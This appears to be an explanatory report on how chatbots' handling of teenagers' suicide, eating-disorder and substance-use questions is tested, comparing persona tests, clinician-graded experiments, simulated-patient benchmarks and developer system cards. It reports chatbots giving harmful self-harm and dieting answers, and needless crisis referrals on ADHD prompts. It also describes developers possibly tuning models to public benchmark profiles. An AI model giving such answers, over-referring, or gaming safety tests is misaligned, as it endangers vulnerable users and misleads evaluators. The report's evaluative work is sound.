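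The crisis test had the most careful design. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists identified 201 of the 390 prompts as calling for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each answer named a hotline, referred the teenager to a professional or another medical resource, or encouraged them to tell a trusted adult.

| Prompts calling for a crisis resource | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
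| --- | --- | --- |
| All 201 | 33% | 23% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The share of answers giving any of these resources, not only a hotline, fell from 77% to 74%. That difference of about six prompts is weak evidence of a decline. Hotline referrals fell more, with the biggest drop on depression, from 63% to 3%. Over the same period, answers that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute wanted at least 95% of answers to give a resource, and ChatGPT missed that target for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania.

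The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these differences. It also did not calculate how often its graders agreed.

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying its own, larger data shows more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both could be right, because the institute measured the share of answers to a fixed set of prompts, while a rise in OpenAI's data could come from more teenagers using ChatGPT or from unnecessary referrals. The institute found such referrals in its tests, where ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one.

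Clinicians who reviewed the answers found much of the content sound. ChatGPT declined to set a minimum calorie target for restricting food and refused to help a girl hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. But after the launch, only 13% of its answers to the 201 prompts included a question, down from almost all of them before. In the earlier answers, it often checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger, which clinicians need to know to judge how urgent a case is.

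The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that ChatGPT generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. *Safety Not Found*, which CCDH published less than seven weeks later, includes examples of ChatGPT recommending ways to self-harm and drugs to induce vomiting. The groups may have used different prompts, responded differently to refusals or defined "harmful" differently. Someone would have to grade both sets of transcripts by the same rules to find out why the findings differ.

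The institute also tested whether ChatGPT would recognise a child who had registered as an adult. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and talked about middle school, puberty and being 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the user's age in its answers but never turned on the teen settings. The test lasted seven days. Fried reports that OpenAI allows up to two weeks to predict a user's age and adds some weaker protections in the meantime. A longer test might have ended differently, but a child could still spend two weeks without the full teen protections.

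Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). In this case, the group still gave the harshest rating on its scale.

### Do parental alerts work?

If a parent links their account to a teenager's, OpenAI promises to notify the parent when it detects certain high-risk situations, including suicide, self-harm and, since September 2026, eating disorders. It aims to send the alert within an hour.

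The Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers: one was suicidal, one injured herself, one restricted her food and one purged. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. The parents received no alerts.

OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and that much of the testing took place before then. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion but does not say how many accounts were in each group.

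The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If the chance of an alert is *a* and the results are independent, the chance that *n* accounts produce no alerts is (1 − *a*)^*n*. "More than a dozen" means at least 13 accounts. With 13, an alert rate of 21% would produce no alerts only about one time in 20, so 13 valid accounts would be good evidence that alerts reach parents in fewer than about a fifth of such conversations. With only five valid accounts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%.

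The institute also received four alerts during its wider testing, all from two accounts that testers had used for weeks.

| Account, registered to a 13-year-old | Prompts | Prompts calling for a crisis resource | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 |
| After launch | 450 | 251 | 2 |

The two alerts before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Those after the launch came within an hour of testing on the topic. One alert can cover a whole conversation, so these results do not show that ChatGPT missed hundreds of alerts. But the alerts after the launch did not show when the conversation had taken place, and no more came as the testers kept discussing suicide and eating disorders.

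The institute infers from this contrast that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. But the older accounts had also been linked for longer, so OpenAI's explanation fits most of the same evidence. The accounts that produced no alert despite being linked for more than three hours support the institute's view. A better test would leave new accounts linked for several days, use half of them for homework and half for sensitive conversations, and then make the same disclosure on all of them.

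Other tests also found that parents were not always alerted. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a rate. According to Newsroom America, CCDH said in *Safety Not Found* that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases.

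These results cover missed alerts but not false ones. A system that alerted parents after every chat would miss nothing, but parents would soon ignore it. An alert can also put a teenager in danger. The institute's suicidal persona lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put her at greater risk. Not sending an alert in that case is not clearly a failure, though the girl would still need help from someone else.

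### How often real children get such answers

A recorded session with a researcher posing as a teenager, like a transcript from a lawsuit, can prove that a chatbot could have given a child a particular harmful answer on a particular date. Unlike a lawsuit, the test can find the failure before anyone is hurt, and another researcher can try to repeat it if the company has not changed the product.

How often real teenagers receive harmful answers also depends on what they ask. The overall rate is the sum of *w* × *h* over all types of question, where *w* is the share of teenagers' questions that are of a given type and *h* is the chance that the chatbot answers that type harmfully. Persona tests estimate *h* for the questions the testers chose, but they do not measure *w*.

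CCDH's 53% rate of harmful answers weights its 60 prompts equally. The rate would be 89% if teenagers used only the 36 prompts that produced harmful answers, each equally often, and probably close to zero if they used only the other 24. Teenagers also use ChatGPT for homework, games and gossip, so most of their questions resemble neither group.

The personas may also differ from real teenagers. Adults wrote the messages and made many of them explicit so that failures would be unmistakable. A frightened 13-year-old may drop a hint, change the subject and return to the problem a week later. Chatbots may handle that child worse than the persona, so failures could be more common in real use than in the tests. Researchers could write more realistic prompts if they had an anonymised sample of what teenagers ask, but only OpenAI can supply one for ChatGPT.

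## Controlled experiments graded by clinicians

Controlled experiments are designed to address two possible objections to persona tests: that the researchers picked unusually dangerous questions, and that a neutral grader would have judged the answers differently. Clinicians rate the risk of each question before any chatbot receives it. Researchers then send the same questions to several chatbots many times under the same conditions. Graders who don't know which chatbot wrote an answer score it against a rubric, a written list of what counts as good or bad.

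Two or more graders score some of the same answers separately, which shows how much the verdict depends on who gives it. The plain percentage of matching verdicts makes graders look better than they are. If two graders each call 70% of answers acceptable, they will agree on 58% of them by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

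Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, graders who agree on 79% of answers have a kappa of only 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly for three or more graders, and researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum for either measure.

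### Suicide questions ranked by risk

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published an experiment of this kind in the journal *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from national statistics to the lethality of methods. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to carry out a suicide.

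*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the team put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. Two researchers then coded all 9,000 answers as direct or not, where a direct answer gave specific information about what the user had asked. *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025) gives 1,000 runs per question, but that would have produced 90,000 answers. Ideally, a chatbot would always answer the safest questions directly and never the most dangerous ones.

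| Risk level set by clinicians | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 100% direct | 100% | 25% |
| High | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chatbots handled the most dangerous questions as the clinicians would have wanted, but were inconsistent on less dangerous ones. ChatGPT directly answered 73% of low-risk questions and 78% of high-risk ones. HealthDay reports that the odds of a direct answer at low, medium and high risk did not differ statistically from the odds at very low risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes the same pattern across four studies, with reasonable performance at the extremes of risk and failures in between.

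These percentages are less reliable than the total of 9,000 answers would suggest, because only five questions were high-risk and four were very low-risk. Gemini would get its scores of 20% and 25% if it always answered one question in each group and never answered the others. The medium-risk group includes both requests for advice from someone with suicidal thoughts and questions about access to lethal means. A good chatbot would treat those differently, so some of the apparent inconsistency comes from how the questions are grouped.

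A direct answer is not necessarily harmful either, since it may be a hotline number for someone who asks for help. Petrova reports that ChatGPT often declined to name online resources for people with suicidal thoughts, and that the hotline it did recommend was out of date. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, cites a study in which only 4% of chatbot answers to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice.

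The models tested are now old. 404 Media reports that the team ran the test in October 2024 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using cloud services instead of the public apps. RAND researchers repeated it in March 2026 with five newer models, using both the apps and the APIs. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is based on 30,000 answers. The table gives the share of direct answers, calculated from the paper's results for each question.

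| Model | High risk, API | High risk, app | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 61% | 41% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 95% | 61% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 65% | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 99% | 18% | 43% | 3% |
| Llama (4 Scout) | 80% | 38% | 17% | 0.2% |

Most of the apps were more cautious than the APIs, in Claude's case by a wide margin. But Gemini's app answered more high-risk questions than its API, and ChatGPT's app answered more very-high-risk ones, mostly because of a single question. The API columns are relevant to people who use a small operator's chatbot built on one of these models. Cantor and colleagues sent no system prompt through the API, and they expect a product with its own safety instructions to fall between the two columns.

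Through the API, Claude was graded as answering the most dangerous questions 0% of the time in 2024 and 48% of the time in 2026. The newer model may be more forthcoming, but the grading also changed, from two people to an AI classifier that checked each answer for any substantive response to the question. Separating these explanations would require regrading the 2024 answers.

Grok's low rate of direct answers in the app has a drawback, because two of the medium-risk questions ask for advice about suicidal thoughts. Grok's API answered both directly every time, while its app never did in 200 attempts. Some of the app's replies may still have named a helpline, since the classifier recorded only whether an answer was direct. The researchers separately checked direct answers to the two riskiest groups of questions and found a crisis referral in 67.5% of them.

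### Conversations with simulated patients

All of these tests used single questions. Multi-turn tests are harder to run because paying people to act suicidal in hundreds of conversations is slow and expensive and raises ethical concerns, so several teams have an AI model play the patient.

In VERA-MH, a free suicide-safety test from the mental health company Spring Health, an AI patient follows one of 100 profiles that set its age, circumstances, level of suicide risk and willingness to discuss that risk (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). Ten profiles with no suicide risk are included to catch false alarms. The researchers recommend two conversations per profile, each up to 30 turns long.

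A second AI model then grades the transcript on five points: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of what an AI should do. The grader answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults. The first fault it finds on a point decides the rating for that point, which can be "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm", so a developer can see which fault lowered a rating.

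*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports on 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, generated with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Of their ratings, 31% were "best practice", 34% "suboptimal" and 24% "high potential for harm". The rest were "not relevant", mainly because the conversation contained no sign of risk.

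Clinicians found that the chatbots dangerously failed to detect risk in only 1.5% of ratings on that point. But in 53% of ratings on assessing the risk, the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in immediate danger. It gave information about possible methods in under 4% of ratings. A test that searched only for forbidden content would have missed the most common serious fault. The Youth AI Safety Institute found the same problem in ChatGPT for Teens, which seldom asked a question before answering.

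A newer round covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Testing one company's model costs about $220, which even a small operator can afford. The test scores only the model's text, so a crisis banner that an app displays beside the conversation earns no credit. Each run produces new conversations, which makes memorising the answers harder, but Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still tune a model to the public profiles or publish only its best run.

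mPACT, a competing set of tests that mpathic (2026) launched in May, relies more on people. In its eating-disorder test, clinicians write the conversations and human evaluators grade the chatbot's replies. Leading models generally avoided harmful answers and often recognised distress, but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a crisis, according to GeekWire. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on suicide, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) also reports that advice tended to get worse as conversations went on. AI labs pay mpathic to improve their models, so it has a commercial interest both in finding problems and in keeping its customers.

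### Eating disorders and substance use

Every chatbot that mpathic tested did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, missing subtle but critical clues. Two studies with published methods help explain why.

Pucci and colleagues combined different user backgrounds and requests into 11,712 prompts, then sent them to small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that were already dated when the study appeared. An eating-disorder clinician graded 268 of the answers and judged 44.7% of those safe. She was a co-author and the only grader, so there is no measure of agreement between graders.

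Llama answered every ordinary food question from users who had mentioned no disorder, but the clinician judged 30% of the answers she graded in that group unsafe. Much of the problem was what the researchers call "food noise", language about calories, restriction and "clean" eating that can feed intrusive thoughts about food. When users with no stated disorder asked for something highly restrictive, she judged 71% of the graded answers from each model unsafe. She judged every full refusal safe, though other clinicians might not.

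Wang and colleagues used newer and larger models. They wrote user biographies that differed in one detail at a time, and found a bias that a simple failure rate would hide. For the same question, the safety score was about 15 points higher for a thin user than for a heavy one in two models, and 25 points higher in Qwen. The models therefore gave less safe answers to heavier users, who can also have eating disorders and are already easy to overlook.

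There is much less research on substance use. VERA-MH covers only suicide, and mPACT's first three tests cover suicide, eating disorders and misinformation. The best clinical evidence is still the small harm-reduction study by Choo and colleagues and the substance-use scenarios in Mock and colleagues' simulated teen conversations. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of chatbots in addiction care, cites two earlier studies that found some answers incomplete, misleading or potentially unsafe.

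In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, participants read AI responses to written cases and rated those about substance misuse about as highly as those about suicide. This looks more reassuring, but only 35 people saw the substance-misuse cases, and they rated qualities such as relevance and empathy. An answer about alcohol withdrawal can be relevant and empathetic and still be medically dangerous.

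A proper test on substance use would need its own scenarios, because a rubric designed for suicide research would cover few of the relevant situations. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, a paper by the developers of a recovery chatbot, lists overdose, withdrawal and the dosing of addiction medicines as topics where a chatbot should send the user to medical care. It also notes that drug use can have legal consequences, which complicates questions about obtaining or hiding drugs.

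### Whether an AI can grade an AI

Clinicians cannot read 30,000 answers, so most of these studies use an AI grader, which may have the same blind spots as the model it grades. If both were trained on the same web pages about dieting, both may treat a harmful diet tip as ordinary advice.

The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that the first version of its AI grader matched clinicians' ratings 60% of the time on how validating and collaborative the chatbot was, and only 41% of the time on how well it probed suicide risk. The clinicians did not agree very well with each other either. The team then broke the rubric into narrow questions and trained the clinicians to use it. In the later study by Bentley and colleagues, the clinicians agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.77, and the AI grader agreed with their majority verdict at 0.81.

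That agreement is good on average but less reassuring for the most serious failures. The clinicians' majority found high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and the four AI graders tested caught between 77% and 85% of them. False alarms partly offset these misses in the totals. GPT-4o, for example, marked 98 ratings as high potential for harm, close to the clinicians' 106, but not all of them were among those 106. An AI grader of this quality can estimate a chatbot's overall failure rate reasonably well, but its judgment of a single conversation shouldn't be treated as final.

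Sword Health (2025), which makes another therapy benchmark, found that its AI grader's rankings of therapy sessions correlated moderately to highly with those of human experts, but a grader can rank sessions well and still miss a rare dangerous reply.

In the eating-disorder study, Wang and colleagues used Claude to grade the models' answers and had one clinician check answers to 30 questions. Agreement between Claude and the clinician was 0.77 on a kappa weighted to count large disagreements more heavily. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%. It was most lenient in the category on helping users hide their symptoms, where it underrated the risk in 25% of cases. The tested models also scored best in that category, so Claude's leniency may explain some of their success. However, the clinician saw only the answers, while Claude also saw the questions,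 which could account for some of the difference in ratings.

Researchers can check whether an AI grader favours its own family of models by having another company's model regrade the same answers. Cantor and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as their grader, then had a Mistral model regrade 250 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The two graders agreed on 97.2% of them, which makes favouritism unlikely. Both companies' models could still share a blind spot, which only a comparison with human graders can reveal. In this study, two human coders agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.92), and the AI grader agreed almost as closely with the human verdicts (kappa 0.89). But the graders only had to decide whether an answer was direct, which is much easier than judging whether it was safe.

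Gringras found that close agreement with clinicians does not make up for a bad rubric. The clinicians who checked VERA-MH all worked for Spring Health, which trained them before they used its rubric. A harder test would use outside clinicians who wrote down their concerns before seeing the rubric.

### Whether a simulated patient behaves like a real one

Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated patients wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. New instructions made their messages shorter and told them to leave if the conversation was no longer useful. In the validation study, clinicians gave the patients a median of 4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health problems, but 3 for the way they communicated. The most common complaint was repetition. In one of the 90 conversations, the AI refused to play the patient.

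A more serious problem is that the simulated patients did not follow their instructions about how much to reveal. The clinicians' impression of a patient's openness matched the assigned level in only 36.5% of ratings. Guarded patients are the hardest to help, and a test meant to include them may contain fewer than its designers think. The clinicians' impression of suicide risk matched the assigned level in 72% of ratings, and when it did not, they nearly always judged the risk to be lower than intended. Wang and colleagues tried simulated users in a pilot but dropped them because the simulated users steered the conversation away from the original question.

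Nobody has a good standard for realism. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but Belli and colleagues point out that people are usually more direct with a chatbot.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) instead studied real conversations, choosing 20,000 at random from Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. An AI grader flagged 800 conversations for possible suicide or self-injury risk. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash had still given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, because the chatbot can recognise a crisis without the classifier.

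Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or three in 800. They acknowledge that this is a minimum, because clinicians did not read the 19,200 conversations that the AI grader left unflagged. The threshold for flagging also rose from one positive result in four runs in the September batch to three in December. All three failures came from September, so the stricter rule may partly explain why December had none.

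The real conversations contained things a simulation would be unlikely to invent. One user had devised a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed it, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and offered help.

### Comparison with the persona tests

In RAND's first experiment, ChatGPT never directly answered the most dangerous questions, but in *Fake Friend* it wrote a suicide plan for a 13-year-old. The two studies tested different models, but that is not the main reason for the contrast. Stamatis and colleagues sent both sets of questions to the same three OpenAI models through the API.

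| Model | RAND's very-high-risk questions answered directly | *Fake Friend* suicide and self-harm prompts answered harmfully | Eating disorders | Substance use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 44% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 29% | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 almost never answered RAND's very-high-risk questions, yet it responded harmfully to 29% of the *Fake Friend* prompts on suicide and self-harm. Because the model and the route were the same, the gap must come from the questions and the definition of failure. RAND's questions are blunt, and models have learned to refuse them. Many of the *Fake Friend* prompts are less obviously dangerous, and CCDH's definition of a harmful answer was broad. A developer that reported only the first column would mislead parents, even though the figures were accurate.

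Slingshot AI also had a reason to choose tests on which its rivals would do badly. Ash scored far better than the OpenAI models on the *Fake Friend* prompts, giving harmful answers to 0.4% of those about suicide and self-harm. But it directly answered only 5% of RAND's very-low-risk questions, most of which ask for statistics. By McBain and colleagues' standard, not answering such questions directly is also a failure.

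The two designs also seem to give conflicting results about apps. In *Fake Friend*, the ChatGPT app gave harmful answers to more prompts than the API did, while in the RAND comparison most apps were safer than their APIs. Cantor and colleagues opened a fresh session for every question and turned off memory where they could, while CCDH's researchers held long conversations. An app's safeguards may stop a blunt first message but weaken over a long conversation. Testing this would require asking the RAND questions at the start of some conversations and near the end of others, in the same app.

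Persona tests and clinical experiments agree on eating disorders. CCDH found a higher rate of harmful responses on eating disorders than on suicide, and mpathic's clinicians reached a similar conclusion with different models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also did worst on eating disorders in the table above. Both kinds of test also find that chatbots handle an open statement of suicidal intent better than a hint. These findings are more trustworthy than any single percentage because the testers used different questions and graders.

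Neither design measures how often real users ask each kind of question. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) partly addresses this for American teenagers. Its trial benchmark tests ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mental health scenarios, then weights the failures using a national survey of how common each problem is among high-school students. But the survey doesn't measure how many teenagers with a problem bring it to a chatbot. A teenager who hides an eating disorder from other people might ask a chatbot about food every day or never mention it.

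## What developers publish about their own tests

Unlike outsiders, developers can test a model before release, with and without its safeguards, and build test questions from real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. They publish some of the results in system cards. But they also choose the questions, the grader and which figures to publish, so the scores are easy to misread.

### What the system cards cover

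The table compares three documents from two developers, so it is not a survey of the industry. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum covers an update to GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September with the company's most capable public model at that point. The last column describes one of Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude models.

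| | OpenAI, GPT-5 addendum | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, 2026 card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm and suicide | Two scores | Several tests, one of them for under-18s | Separate section |
| Eating disorders | No separate score | Separate score for under-18s | Separate section |
| Substance use | No separate score | Part of a wider category for under-18s | No separate section |
| Main measure | Share of answers with no disallowed content | Share of answers that follow OpenAI's policies | Responses to harmful and to harmless requests |
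| Single answers or conversations | Not stated | Includes whole conversations | Both |
| Minors | No test of answers to minors | Six categories of test | Section on child safety |

Substance use gets the least attention. None of the 13 categories OpenAI scored in the addendum is named for it. In the GPT-6 Astra tests for under-18s, it shares a category with other age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, so a good score there would not show whether the model handles a question about alcohol as well as one about a dangerous online challenge.

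Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. If those contexts included drug use, the extra detail could have helped some users stay alive or given others instructions they should not have had, and readers would need to see the answers to tell which.

A heading can also suggest a broader test than the developer ran. "Child safety" may refer to how a chatbot answers children, or to whether it refuses to help adults who want to exploit them. A parent needs to know about both, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

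Developers have been adding tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, has separate sections on users under 18, simulated mental health conversations and a test called MentalHealthBench.

OpenAI names no outside tester in its descriptions of GPT-6 Astra's self-harm and eating-disorder tests. Outside organisations did test the model for other risks. Apollo Research looked for deception, the UK AI Security Institute for unauthorised cyberattacks, and the security company Gray Swan for ways to hijack the model with hidden instructions.

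### What a score of 0.95 means

OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.1 that GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster version of the model, scored 0.950 in the "self-harm/instructions" category of a test set called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI modelled the conversations in this set on difficult examples from real use, and deliberately included cases that its existing models were not yet answering well.

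The model answers each item, and an AI grader checks the answer against OpenAI's policy on self-harm. An answer counts as "not unsafe" if the grader finds nothing the policy disallows. The score is the share of answers that pass, so 0.950 means 95 in every 100 passed.

A reply could pass this check without asking whether the user is in immediate danger. Failing to ask this was the most common serious fault in the study by Bentley and colleagues.

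The score's precision depends on the number of test items, which OpenAI did not give for any category in the October addendum. If GPT-5.1 Instant answered 100 items, its true pass rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. With 1,000 items, the range would narrow to 93% to 96%. A rise from 0.93 to 0.95 is therefore more likely to be due to chance in a small test than in a large one.

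Nor does 0.95 mean that ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer to one in 20 people who mention self-harm. Suppose that 2% of real conversations on the subject are as hard as the test, that the model fails 5% of those, and that it fails 0.1% of the easier ones. The overall failure rate is then

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 500. If 20% of the conversations were that hard, the rate would be about one in 90. These shares are invented, but OpenAI could estimate the real ones from its own traffic. The company warns in both documents that error rates on its hard test sets do not represent average use. That is correct, but it leaves the reader without any rate for average use. The test score is not an upper limit either, because real conversations can be difficult in ways that nobody thought to test.

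OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in long simulated conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, with an AI playing the user and reacting to each answer. The published score is the share of the model's messages that follow policy, so it doesn't show how many conversations contain a bad reply. Suppose the score is 95% and each conversation contains 20 replies from the model. If failures are independent, about 64% of conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If instead every reply failed in some conversations and none failed in the rest, only 5% of conversations would be affected. For a suicidal user, the number of conversations with a dangerous reply matters more than the total number of such replies.

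### OpenAI's update of October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better, and on 27 October it published test results. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported an estimated 65% fall in substandard answers on suicide and self-harm in actual use. It also reported automated tests on conversations chosen for their difficulty. In those tests, according to The Decoder, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence.

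Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The reduction was smallest for psychosis and mania, based on 677 answers. The automated tests used the previous version of GPT-5 as the baseline, so the two sets of figures do not measure the same change.

OpenAI reported that pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If each clinician called 70% of answers desirable, that would be a kappa of only about 0.31 to 0.45, well below the agreement Bentley and colleagues reached after training their clinicians on narrower questions. Another panel might therefore have found a noticeably larger or smaller improvement.

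The self-harm results became harder to interpret when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November. In the new system card, OpenAI again compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 in categories with the same names, but the scores differed from those it had published earlier.

| Test | August version | October version | Fall in failing answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard conversations on suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
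| Self-harm/intent, October addendum | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm/intent, GPT-5.1 card | 89.3% | 89.3% | None |
| Self-harm/instructions, October addendum | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| Self-harm/instructions, GPT-5.1 card | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |

In the October addendum, the update nearly halved failures when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, but in the later card it made no difference to those failures. The improvement on requests for instructions is more convincing because it appears in both documents. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grader between the two publications, and ordinary variation between runs could account for part of the gap. Anyone who read only the addendum would be too confident about the update's effect on people who say they want to hurt themselves.

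Later models did not improve on everything. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly higher than the October version on both self-harm tests but lower on mental health (0.883 against 0.944) and emotional reliance (0.945 against 0.986). By September 2026 OpenAI was using a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the baseline for GPT-6 Astra, and it reported gains on self-harm in its simulated conversations and its tests for under-18s. The largest gains for under-18s were on eating disorders and on the category of age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

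### The developer chooses the test

A test built from an old model's mistakes will exaggerate how much safer a newer model is. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 10% of questions, with no connection between which ones they fail. If a developer tests both on only the questions the old model got wrong, the old model scores zero and the new one scores 90%.

The effect is smaller in practice because real models share many weaknesses, but it probably accounts for some of the rise from 27% to 92% on psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get round a model's refusals. It says lower scores for earlier models are "expected" because the prompts were designed to break those models.

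Developers also use tests to improve their models. OpenAI says its simulated mental health conversations helped make its models safer. But a model improved with a particular simulation may do better on that simulation than with real users. OpenAI guarded against this for some other risks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking program that it had kept out of training, and it wrote several tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respects restrictions only after training had finished. It mentions no such precaution for the self-harm conversations.

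The developer also decides whether to test the model alone or with the product's safeguards. OpenAI ran the main GPT-6 Astra safety tests without ChatGPT's safeguards, so the scores are probably worse than the app's would be. It ran the under-18 tests with the teen protections switched on. For the hardest conversations about self-harm, where no single message reveals the danger, it tested the model both alone and with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A reader who compares these results without noticing which safeguards were on could mistake the effect of a safeguard for an improvement in the model.

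Anthropic reported in its system cards that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed this, and weaknesses in some areas of child safety, by changing the system prompt of its app, claude.ai. Operators that use the models through the API do not get that fix, so it does not cover people who use the models in other companies' apps. RAND found a similar gap between the API and the app in an earlier Claude model.

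That admission is also evidence that the self-reported results in system cards are not simply advertising. Anthropic published an unfavourable result on one of the most sensitive subjects it tests, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower on mental health.

A model can score better than its predecessor and still not be safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a new model had improved on an older one in all six under-18 categories. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute assessed ChatGPT for Teens against its own view of what teenagers need and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product until it was safe. The institute did find that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

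### Tests change from one model to the next

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. Once nearly every model scores 0.99, a test can no longer show which is better, which is why OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks. Policies also change, so an answer that passed last year may fail now. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

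The warning is honest, but it makes long-term progress hard to measure. A new card usually compares a model with its recent predecessors. A reader who wants to know whether ChatGPT handles suicidal users better than it did two years ago would have to combine several short-term comparisons, each based on a different test. The two sets of GPT-5 results show how unreliable this can be, because the scores changed while the model versions stayed the same.

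The scoring rule can reverse a result. Long replies tend to score higher on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, because they are more likely to include something that earns points under the rubric. OpenAI therefore publishes both a raw score and a length-adjusted score.

| HealthBench score | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Adjusted for length | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |

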